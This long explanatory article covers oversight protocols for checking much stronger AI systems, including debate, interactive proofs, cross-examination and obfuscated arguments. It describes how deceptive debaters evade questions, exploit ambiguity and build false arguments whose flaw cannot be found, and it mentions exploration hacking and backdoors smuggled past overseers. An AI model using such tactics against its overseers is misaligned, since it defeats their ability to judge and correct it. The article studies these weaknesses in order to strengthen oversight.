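# Oversight protocols meant to work across large capability gaps

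## What it means to check a much stronger system

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a person or a program decides whether to accept the work of an AI system. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseer and the system. When the gap is small, the overseer can usually read the work and judge it. When the gap is large, this may fail, and researchers have proposed several protocols meant to work even then. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. In an interactive proof, a judge questions a single system that it does not trust. Other proposals train a strong model and a weak checker against each other, or require the system to write a formal proof that a small program can check line by line.

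Developers need such protocols because they train a model by rewarding good outputs and decide how far to trust it by examining more of its outputs. Both go wrong if the judgements are wrong. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe scalable oversight as the problem of giving accurate feedback during training although human judges have limited skill and time. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, give the example of a person trying to judge a move by the Go program AlphaGo. A game of Go ends with a winner, but a research plan can look right for years while containing a flaw that only its author could have pointed out. Shah and colleagues aim for a judgement as good as a person would reach if they understood all of the system's reasons and could reflect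 on them without limit.

### Plans that depend on small steps

Many plans deal with a large capability gap by dividing it into small ones. People oversee a model slightly more able than themselves, that model helps to oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. According to the essay *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, this is a central feature of the plans of both Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leike (2026), who works at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that developers need only build a trustworthy model about as good as they are at alignment research, whose work they can still read, and that this model can take on the harder problem of superintelligence. He expects a fairly continuous transition, but accepts that many current methods will no longer work the same way once people stop understanding what models do. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume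 "approximate continuity", meaning no large jumps in general capability while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually, so they do not require their approach to withstand arbitrarily capable systems.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain succeeds. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to get something past another, such as a backdoor in a program. They rated the models' skill on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed only about 60% of the time. With the best number of steps for each game, the estimated chance of overseeing a model 400 points more capable was between 9.4% and 13.5% in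 three of the games. In the debate game it was 51.7%, but a judge who guesses there scores 50%. The games are simple and the deceptive models were only following a prompt, so the percentages are a poor guide to real systems. A more general result is that extra steps help when the task favours the overseer, but when it favours the evader the best choice is a single step, which usually fails.

The steps in capability from one model to the next may not stay small. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's figures that its base models' error in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the four years before. A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that two years of delayed research and scaling may have arrived together. That would make the trend less alarming as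 a forecast, but a backlog that arrives in one model is still a large step for an overseer. The難 difficulty comes from the distance between a model and whatever oversees it, rather than from the speed of progress itself, on which Shah and colleagues assume no limit. Laboratories could agree to keep the steps small. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

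A guarantee that didn't rely on small steps would have to hold for every possible system being checked, however capable. The judge would need to do only a modest amount of work and would have at most a small probability of accepting a wrong answer, whatever the system did. Computer scientists have proved theorems of this form since the 1980s.

### Checking a written answer

These theorems concern two parties, a weak judge (or verifier) and a strong prover. The judge is a person, a small model or a simple program that decides whether to accept an answer. The prover argues for an answer, and the judge has no reason to trust it. For example, when a plumber tells a householder that the boiler needs replacing, the plumber is the prover and the householder is the judge.

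Theorists usually model a limited judge as one that works in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For example, sorting a list of n names by comparing every name with every other takes about n² comparisons, or 10,000 for a list of 100. By contrast, going through every possible selection of names from the same list would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

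A sudoku shows how such a judge can check work that it could not have done. The solver must fill in a partly completed 9-by-9 grid so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3-by-3 boxes contains all the digits from 1 to 9. To check the result, the judge reads the nine cells in each of these 27 groups, for a total of 243 readings, and compares the given digits with the original puzzle. If the puzzle had 55 empty cells, there were 9⁵⁵ ways to fill them, or about 3 × 10⁵². Good solving methods avoid trying most of these, and a computer can solve a newspaper sudoku almost instantly. The difference between checking and solving becomes clear in larger puzzles. On an N-by-N grid, checking takes about 3N² readings, while the worst-case time of every known general solving method grows faster than any fixed power of N.

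NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof, called a certificate, that a polynomial-time judge can verify. For sudoku, the problem is whether a given puzzle has a solution, and the certificate is the completed grid. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking a certificate to reading a proof in a book, where the reader cannot ask the author questions.

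Leike gives a similar asymmetry as a reason for optimism about AI. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he argued that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. This is a conjecture in the case of alignment research, whereas solutions to NP problems are easy to check by definition.

Two properties make a check trustworthy. Completeness means that the judge accepts a correct answer from an honest prover. Soundness means that the judge rejects a wrong answer, except with small probability, whatever the prover does. The sudoku check has both properties. It always accepts a correct grid and always rejects one with a mistake, such as two 7s in one row, however intelligent the solver is.

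Checking a completed grid doesn't help when the prover claims that a puzzle has no solution, and nobody has found a short certificate that works for all such puzzles. Many questions about games look harder still. They belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. One is whether the first player can force a win at noughts and crosses on a very large board. A computer can try the lines of play one at a time and reuse the same memory, because it only has to store the current line. A written proof of the win would seem to need a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent might make, and it soon becomes too long for anyone to read. PSPACE contains NP, and theorists assume that it is much larger.

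### Checking by asking questions

A judge who may ask questions and toss coins can check more than one who may only read. *A Proof Checking View of Parameterized Complexity* (2012) traces this idea to work in the 1980s by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who introduced interactive proofs, and by Babai.

The standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, alike in every other way. The judge is colour-blind and cannot tell them apart. The prover, who sees colours, claims that they differ. The judge holds one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, and either swaps the balls or leaves them, depending on a secret coin toss. Then the judge shows the balls again and asks the prover whether they were swapped.

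If the balls are different colours, the prover can see whether they were swapped and is right every time. If they are the same colour, the prover sees the same thing with or without a swap. The sight of the balls then contains no information about the coin, so even a highly intelligent prover has to guess, and is right with probability 1/2. The tosses are independent, so a false claim survives k rounds with probability (1/2)ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,048,576 after 20 rounds. If the prover is right in all 20, the judge has strong evidence that the colours differ, despite never having seen the difference.

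This figure is the chance that the judge accepts the claim in one run of the test if the claim is false. If the balls are identical, a prover who can restart the whole test a million times has about a 61% chance of passing at least once. The judge can also be too strict. If an honest prover answers wrongly in 5% of rounds, a rule that requires 20 right answers out of 20 accepts a true claim only 36% of the time. Accepting 17 or more raises that to 98%, but it also raises a cheating prover's chance of passing to about 1 in 780, and the judge needs more rounds to lower it again. The test also requires a fair coin whose result stays hidden from the prover. A prover who glimpses the judge's hands or learns to predict the swaps can pass with two identical balls.

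The same method works on a mathematical problem. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. If the prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic, the judge secretly picks one, renames its points at random, and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the claim is true, an unlimited prover can always answer correctly, but if it is false, the prover has to guess. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) gives this as an example of a problem not known to be in NP, so questioning the prover lets the judge check a claim for which a short certificate may not exist.

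*Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) contains a compact general definition. An interactive proof is a conversation between a polynomial-time verifier that can toss coins and a prover with no limit on its computation. For a judge V and a statement x, with small error probabilities ε and δ, the two conditions are:

- Completeness: if x is true, there is a prover for which Pr[V accepts x] ≥ 1 − ε.
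- Soundness: if x is false, then Pr[V accepts x] ≤ δ for every prover.

In the two-ball test with 20 rounds and a prover who makes no mistakes, the verifier never rejects a true claim (ε = 0) and accepts a false one with probability at most 2⁻²⁰ (δ = 2⁻²⁰). Because the bound on δ applies to every prover, the guarantee holds across a capability gap of any size. Interactive proofs of this kind exist for every problem in PSPACE, and a debate between two debaters with unlimited computing power can settle the same problems.

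Claims such as "this summary is fair" or "this experiment is safe to run" can't be checked by exact rules, unlike claims about sudokus, balls and graphs. Theorists represent such claims mathematically by using an oracle, a function that a party can question but not inspect. A cook who asks a taster which of two soups is saltier is using the taster as an oracle, because the cook gets an answer but no account of how the taster reached it. In work on AI oversight, the oracle usually stands for human judgement, and the protocol can ask it only a limited number of questions.

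The protocol's answers are then only as good as the oracle's. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that human biases are highly correlated across time and across judges. This matters because the two-ball test relies on repetition. Twenty coin tosses bring the error below one in a million because the tosses are independent, whereas twenty people who share a bias may all give the same wrong answer.

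### Questions for every proposal

Guarantees of this kind differ mainly in their conditions, and five questions bring the conditions out.

Who may be arbitrarily strong? For a large gap, the answer has to include the party under suspicion.

A protocol may allow a weaker judge but still require two strong parties to be roughly equal in capability, which moves the problem of a capability gap from the judge to those two parties. UK AISI points out that one recent form of debate even requires one party to have more computing power than the other by a certain factor.

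The judge's task can be as easy as comparing digits or as hard as answering factual questions without error. A judge who lacks knowledge also has a different handicap from one who lacks time.

Which problems does the guarantee cover? A theorem about exactly defined claims may not extend to advice or plans.

The resources an oversight protocol needs include the honest prover's computation, the judge's time, and the number of questions put to people. The classical theorems allow the honest prover unlimited computation, which no real system has.

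The two examples and the stepwise plans come out as follows.

| Question | Filled-in sudoku | Two balls | Stepwise oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be arbitrarily strong? | Whoever fills in the grid | Whoever answers about the swap | Nobody |
| Who must match whom? | Nobody | Nobody | Each overseer must come close to the next model |
| What must the judge get right? | Reading and comparing digits | A fair, hidden coin and a record of each swap | Enough judgements of the next model's work to train and test it |
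| Which problems? | Those in NP | Claims that two things differ, if the prover can tell them apart | Any task in principle, with no general theorem |
| What does it cost? | 243 readings to check; possibly a very long search to solve large puzzles | 20 rounds for an error below one in a million | A round of oversight per generation, with a risk of failure at each |

### Correct verdicts, correct rewards and safe systems

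Training an AI system with an oversight protocol involves three separate guarantees: that the verdict is correct, that training rewards correct answers, and that the trained system is safe. People can easily mistake a theorem about the protocol for a guarantee about the system.

Completeness and soundness concern the verdict. An honest verdict is not always correct, because a system can give its best guess and be wrong. UK AISI notes that the theorems for a recent debate protocol are about correctness and guarantee nothing for problems where no perfect answer exists. It would like a weaker theorem that at least guarantees that the system gives its honest best guess.

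Reliable verdicts do not guarantee that training rewards honesty. Suppose a developer trains the prover in the two-ball test by giving it one point whenever the judge accepts the claim and nothing otherwise. If the balls are identical, a prover that admits it earns nothing, while one that bluffs earns about a millionth of a point on average. The reward therefore favours bluffing very slightly, although the test is as sound as before. Deducting more than about a millionth of a point for each rejected claim reverses this. The developer has to choose the reward rule separately because the proof of soundness does not determine it. Training must also find the behaviour that the rule favours. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them.

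Oversight protocols address reward misspecification, where the reward favours the wrong thing. Researchers distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, where the reward was right but the system pursues something else in new situations. A model could earn full marks from a perfect judge throughout training and still behave badly on unfamiliar inputs. Shah and colleagues therefore treat it as a separate task to work out where a model needs oversight to behave well outside training.

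Buhl and colleagues describe what a developer would have to show to get from a debate theorem to a safe deployment. Training must have come close to the equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain by changing strategy, and at such an equilibrium the system must err in at most a small fraction of cases. Continued training must keep the error rate from rising during use, and the setting must be able to tolerate errors at that rate. The protocol provides only the bound on errors at equilibrium. The tolerance condition is demanding because an error rate of one in a thousand allows a thousand mistakes in a million actions, and a bound on the average doesn't determine which actions those will be. Their sketch therefore covers only a slightly superhuman research agent working in an offline datacentre, and they do not think anyone can yet build a strong safety argument on it.

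## Debate between two unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two debaters, usually copies of one model, see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and the model learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did with Go. After training, a user can take the opening answer without running the debate.

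Suppose the question is where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer, because neither would have changed the result. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, Bob wins, because Bali was a good enough reply to her original answer.

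The proposal assumes that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, Irving and colleagues expect both debaters to do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Whether the assumption holds for human judges is an empirical question. For judges that are polynomial-time programs, they prove that every problem in PSPACE has such a judge and a debate of polynomial length in which perfect play gives the right answer.

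### The proof as a game

The proof uses quantified Boolean formulas. These are statements about variables that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), where "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) introduces each variable. Here is one with three variables:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

In words, there is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes all three brackets true. Alice claims the statement is true, and Bob claims it is false. Alice chooses values for the ∃ variables and Bob chooses the value for the ∀ variable, in the order written. The judge then puts the three values into the brackets, and Alice wins if all three brackets are true.

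1. Alice sets x = 1, which makes the first bracket true whatever happens next.
2. Bob sets y = 0, so the second bracket now depends on z.
3. Alice sets z = 1. The second bracket is true because of z, and the third because y is 0.
4. The judge checks the brackets and Alice wins.

If Bob had set y = 1, Alice would have won with z = 0. Opening with x = 0 would have been a mistake, because Bob could then have made the first bracket false by setting y = 0.

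If the order changes to ∃x ∃z ∀y and the brackets stay the same, the statement becomes false, because Alice has to fix z before Bob chooses y. If Alice sets z = 1, Bob sets y = 1 and the third bracket fails. If Alice sets z = 0, Bob sets y = 0 and the second bracket fails.

The same holds for a formula of any length, as we can show by working backwards from the last move. Once every variable has a value, the judge's check determines the winner. If Alice makes the last move, she can win exactly when at least one of the two values leads to a win for her, which is what "there is" means. If Bob makes it, Alice can win exactly when both values lead to a win for her, which is what "for every" means. Repeating this reasoning back to the first variable shows that Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false.

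The remaining step is to turn any PSPACE problem into such a formula. A computation that uses s bits of memory can run for about 2ˢ steps before it repeats itself, which is too many to write out. Alice claims that it ends in "yes" and states the contents of the memory at the halfway point. If her claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks that half. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and they continue until, after about s exchanges, a single step is left for the judge to check. Each exchange adds about s bits to the formula ("there is a midpoint such that, for each half, ..."), so its total length is around s². With 100 bits of memory, the computation may take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but the debate takes only about 100 exchanges.

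### Why one path is enough

A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible plays, and the judge sees one. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She splits the total into four below 8 and three from 8 to 15, and Bob disputes the second figure. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second again. Alice says there is one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, Bob picks 14–15, and Alice has to name either 14 or 15 as the prime. The judge tests only that number. Because the two parts must add up to the previous claim each time, at least one part of a false claim is also false, and Bob can dispute that part. For 100-bit numbers, this takes about 100 rounds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ tests.

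The judge directly sees only one branch of the debate, but the result is informative because each debater would have steered towards any branch it could win. An amateur learns which of two Go professionals is better in the same way, by watching one game and counting the score at the end.

A transcript therefore doesn't prove a statement by itself. In the false version of the formula, suppose Alice sets x = 1 and z = 1, and Bob mistakenly sets y = 0. All three brackets are then true, so the judge accepts a false statement despite checking everything correctly.

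The judge may not have to read the whole path. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In their method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in the judge's own calculation, and Bob gives the position of one that is wrong. For a million operations, the judge reads about 20 bits to find the position and three more to check the operation. This saves time only for the judge, since Alice must still write out a million results and Bob must go through them.

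### Training schemes and complexity classes

Irving and colleagues compare training schemes by the number of moves in the corresponding game. In the table, q is the question and H is the judge, a polynomial-time program standing in for the human.

| Moves | What has to be true for "yes" | Class | Training scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
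| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| n (fixed) | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ... H(q, x₀, x₁, ...) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ... H(q, x₀, x₁, ...) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

P contains the problems that the judge can solve alone. In supervised learning, people supply the answers, so the model learns to do what people can already do. In reinforcement learning, they only have to recognise a good answer, as with a completed sudoku. The classes ΣₙP lie between NP and PSPACE, and each level adds one more switch between "there is" and "for every".

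*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 forum post, extended this ranking to other proposals, and its follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, revised it. In one of these proposals, recursive reward modelling, people evaluate a model with help from other models. The revised ranking puts it at EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, while debate stays at PSPACE. These are lower bounds that assume a perfectly trained model.

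A reader objected that physical machines cannot solve problems outside P efficiently, so nobody can build the perfect players whose behaviour the proofs describe. Another replied that knowing what perfect players would do is still useful, just as it is useful to know that a learning algorithm would converge with unlimited data. The objection is right that the guarantee does not cover trained models, since the theorem assumes perfect play. Irving and colleagues make a weaker claim. They call the complexity classes analogies and take the theorem to show that, in principle, debate is limited by the strength of the models and not by the supervision that people can give.

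### Older results

The mathematics is much older than the proposal. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981), in *Alternation*, studied machines whose computations branch in two ways. At an "existential" step, which corresponds to Alice's move, the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts. At a "universal" step, which corresponds to Bob's, it accepts only if all of them do. They proved that polynomial-time machines of this kind solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, and noted the connection to winning strategies in games.

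Later work replaced the two kinds of branching with two opposing provers. Feige and Kilian (1997), in *Making Games Short*, considered provers who each exchange private messages with the judge. One round is then enough for PSPACE, and polynomially many rounds are enough for EXP. In the 2018 debate protocol, each side sees everything the other has said, so the protocol reaches only PSPACE.

Canetti and colleagues made a practical version for ordinary computing in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A weak computer gives the same job to several servers and is guaranteed to find the right result if at least one server is honest. The researchers built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. The honest server needs little more than the ability to run the program, but an honest debater may have to do far more because the 2018 theorem covers problems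 that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

### Questioning a copy

Plain debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out perfect play with about as much memory as one transcript takes up. In research at OpenAI in 2019, described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into a practical form of this limit when they had people debate physics puzzles. Many concepts were too complicated to define in the space available, and dishonest debaters exploited the ambiguity.

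One puzzle concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't imply a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but there is no increase. When challenged on either step, the debater could choose the meaning that made that step true.

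Their remedy is cross-examination, in which Bob may question a copy of Alice from the moment she made the statement. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt its answer to the step Bob is about to attack. If it says "only the ice", Bob attacks the inference, and if it says "ice and air", Bob attacks the premise. If several copies give different answers, Bob shows the judge the contradiction. With language models, making a copy only means running the model again on the transcript up to that point. People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues had to devise substitutes, such as teams of two in which one partner waits outside the room.

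Cross-examination raises the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is like NP, except that the certificate for a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. For example, suppose Alice claims that a sudoku with 2¹⁰⁰ rows has a solution. A short program gives the number, if any, printed in each cell, but the solution is far too long to write down in the debate. In a plain debate, Bob could ask about individual cells, but Alice would see all the questions and could invent numbers that fit her earlier answers.

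With cross-examination, Bob puts each question to a fresh copy of Alice from the start of the debate, which knows only which cell it must fill in. If each copy's answer depends only on the cell, the answers together describe one fixed grid. When the puzzle has no solution, that grid must contain a mistake, such as a number repeated in one row. Bob finds the two conflicting cells and asks a separate copy about each, and the judge compares the two numbers. If the copies vary their answers at random, Bob can repeat a question until two answers differ. When the puzzle does have a solution, an honest Alice always answers from the same one, and Bob finds no mistake. Police use the same principle when they question suspects separately. Theorists had already proved that a judge can check every problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot communicate.

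Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game with copies, unlike plain debate, has no equilibrium. A debater does better if its opponent can't predict it, but its copies must agree with one another, and the opponent is a copy too. They compare this to two pairs playing rock-paper-scissors, where partners must make the same move and all four players think alike, so opponents can predict any method partners use to coordinate. If there is no equilibrium, it is unclear what training would settle on, however large the class of problems.

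### The 2018 experiment with digits

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Only the debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel of the handwriting to the judge, up to a total of 4 or 6. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so the experiment approximated perfect play without training any debaters.

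The table gives the percentage of images on which the judge was right.

| Pixels | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's headline result comes from the last column, but the comparison is uneven because the judge chooses between only two digits when the liar has committed to one, and among all ten when there is no debate. The liar did get to use whichever of the nine possible lies worked best. In the middle column the judge still chooses among all ten digits, so the gains there of 11.5 and 15 points are better evidence that an honest debater helps. The large difference between the two debate columns shows how much a liar benefits from not having to commit to one digit.

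Successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the handwriting, so an honest debater couldn't show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them, and they had an advantage over the judge because they saw the picture, not because they reasoned better. The experiment was an early illustration and provides little evidence about arguments in words.

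### What the debaters must be able to do

The theorem allows any gap between the judge and the debaters. It also puts no limit on the dishonest debater, provided that the honest one always finds a winning reply, which unlimited computing power ensures. Real systems do not play perfectly, so the debaters' relative strength matters. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that if one debater, Alice, is too strong, she may be able to lie in ways that the other, Bob, cannot refute.

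Using two copies of the same model is an easy way to get equally strong debaters, but the order of moves can still favor one of them. In the 4-pixel game with an uncommitted liar, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when moving second, but only 51.0% when moving first. Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters move simultaneously, or playing each debate twice, reversing the order the second time.

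Debate also requires one debater to argue for the truth. In the formal game one always does, because one side claims "yes" and the other "no". In the 2018 protocol the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. If both give the same wrong answer, either could gain by switching to the right one, but only if it can work out what that is, and two copies of a model are likely to have the same blind spots. The game has to stay zero-sum because if both debaters were rewarded for seeming honest, they could agree on a consistent lie.

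Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is true by construction in the formal game. A false claim always has a winning reply, and because the liar has to defend every step, the honest debater needs to expose only one flaw. Early evidence with human judges was less encouraging. In Barnes and colleagues' free-form physics debates, dishonest debaters evaded questions and steered attention away from the weak points in their arguments. The debates did not work reliably even with able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

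The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Irving and colleagues think that debate needs a judge above some threshold of ability, and they do not know whether people are above it. Unlike the corresponding theorem for a single prover, this one still holds if the judge consults human judgement as an oracle, but it assumes the oracle's answers are correct.

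The halving method works when every step of a computation is determined in advance, but randomness causes a further problem. If Alice is simulating something with random events, such as the weather, she can choose those events so that each step looks plausible even though the overall outcome is extremely improbable. Bob then has no single wrong step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real debaters could learn to play the resulting game.

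The most serious difficulty is how much the protocol demands of the honest debater. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that honest play under the 2018 protocol may require simulating exponentially many steps. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error, which for 100-bit numbers means counting primes in ranges of up to about 2⁹⁹ numbers. If Bob can't do this, a false argument may survive even when his opponent can't do it either, because neither debater can find the flaw.

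## Obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find

An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into so many parts that nobody can feasibly locate the flaw, not even a debater who knows there is one. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report encountering the problem in their physics debates at OpenAI. They fixed several other weaknesses in the rules but found no fix for this one.

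### Debates between people

Barnes and colleagues had two debaters who understood a question argue before a judge who did not, with one defending the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. They wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The team chose puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, like the one about the iceberg, because these need a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation to argue about.

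The researchers introduced a screening test because some of the online workers they had hired as judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly. To pass, a worker had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who read carefully but would still find the puzzles hard.

The debates began as free text. The researchers played, looked for strategies a liar could win with, and changed the rules to block those strategies.

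| Weakness | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| The liar ignores awkward questions and steers the debate elsewhere | Both debaters make a few short claims and object to each other's; the next round is about one disputed claim |
| One debater sets the terms, and the other can only attack | Both put forward an argument at the same time, and both attack |
| Every claim is true, but together they suggest something false | The debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
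| It is unclear what counts as "true" | The judge compares two answers to a question |
| The liar changes the meaning of a phrase to suit each challenge | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| The liar returns to the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the score |
| An overconfident estimate usually beats an accurate one | The score depends on the probabilities the debaters gave |
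| A debater knows that two claims can't both be true, but not which is false | Each answer assumes that the opponent's earlier answers are true |

Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar overstates it at 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the liar wins 98% of the time. The researchers instead scored the debaters by the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, which measures the evidence for one over the other. The liar then gains 0.02 points if the claim is true and loses 5.3 if it is false, an average loss of about 0.09. A debater therefore gets the highest average score by giving an honest estimate.

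The remaining problem appeared in a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she could argue that pressure is lower where water flows faster (Bernoulli's principle), so the pressure differs between the pipes, and that higher pressure makes water squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't point to the wrong step. Under the rules at the time, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

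Barnes and Christiano later worked out a general method for constructing such arguments. The liar picks a relevant sub-claim that an honest debater might also make and that has about an even chance of being true if the liar's answer is wrong. The liar argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both claims in the same way. As far as the researchers could tell, this worked for every physics question they had studied, and the results looked like honest arguments. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence is a set of examples from a small group of skilled players, with no measured failure rate.

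### What makes an argument obfuscated

An argument is obfuscated if it meets three conditions:

- Its conclusion is false, and both debaters know this.
- It contains a few false steps among so many true ones that checking steps at random is unlikely to find an error.
- Neither debater can work out in feasible time which steps are false.

The honest debater can only say that each step of an obfuscated argument is probably right but that at least one is wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a true argument. Checking a step rarely helps the judge tell the two apart, because the steps of the obfuscated argument are almost always right too. The honest debater might still win by convincing the judge that a flaw in the true argument would have been easy to find. Obfuscation succeeds when the honest debater can't show this, for example because their only reason for believing it is an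 intuition from solving many similar problems.

A covered coin shows how the splitting works. Suppose both debaters know that a shop is shut, but the liar says it is open and gives two reasons: the coin landed heads, and if the coin landed heads, the shop is open. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. If the coin shows heads, the "if" statement is false, and if it shows tails, the statement about the coin is false. So exactly one reason is false, and neither debater knows which. The liar can split each reason again with another covered coin. After d rounds there are 2ᵈ statements, and exactly one of them is false.

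The recipe requires relevant sub-claims because no judge would believe that a coin has anything to do with a shop's opening hours.

### The prime-number example

Suppose the question is whether a large number x is prime, and x is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that x is composite, meaning not prime, without finding its factors. If an odd number x is prime, dividing 2ˣ⁻¹ by x always leaves a remainder of 1. For x = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, although the calculation doesn't reveal that it equals 7 × 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this idea, works quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

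Alice, the liar, claims that x is prime. Every composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. If x is 91, the intervals have to cover the numbers from 2 to 9.

1. Alice claims that there is no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9.
2. Bob disputes 6 to 9, so Alice claims that neither 6 nor 7 is a factor, and neither 8 nor 9.
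3. Bob disputes the pair 6 and 7, and Alice has to defend each number separately.
4. Bob picks 7, the judge divides 91 by 7, and Alice loses.

Bob wins because 91 is small enough for him to try every number. If he had to guess, he would need to be right three times in a row, which has a probability of 1/8. In general, if Alice splits each claim into q parts for d rounds, there are qᵈ possible final claims. If exactly one is false, the chance that Bob reaches it by guessing is

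(1/q)ᵈ = 1/qᵈ

With ten parts and six rounds, the chance is one in a million. Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Its square root is about 10³⁰⁸, so Bob would expose the lie about once in 10³⁰⁸ debates. Repeating the debate doesn't help, because Bob needs about 0.7 × qᵈ repetitions for an even chance of finding the flaw. Checking half of the final claims one by one would give the same chance with less work.

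Under the last rule in the table, Bob can at least say that if none of the other intervals contains a factor, the remaining interval must. But Alice can keep dividing that interval until the judge tests a single number, which is almost certainly not a factor.

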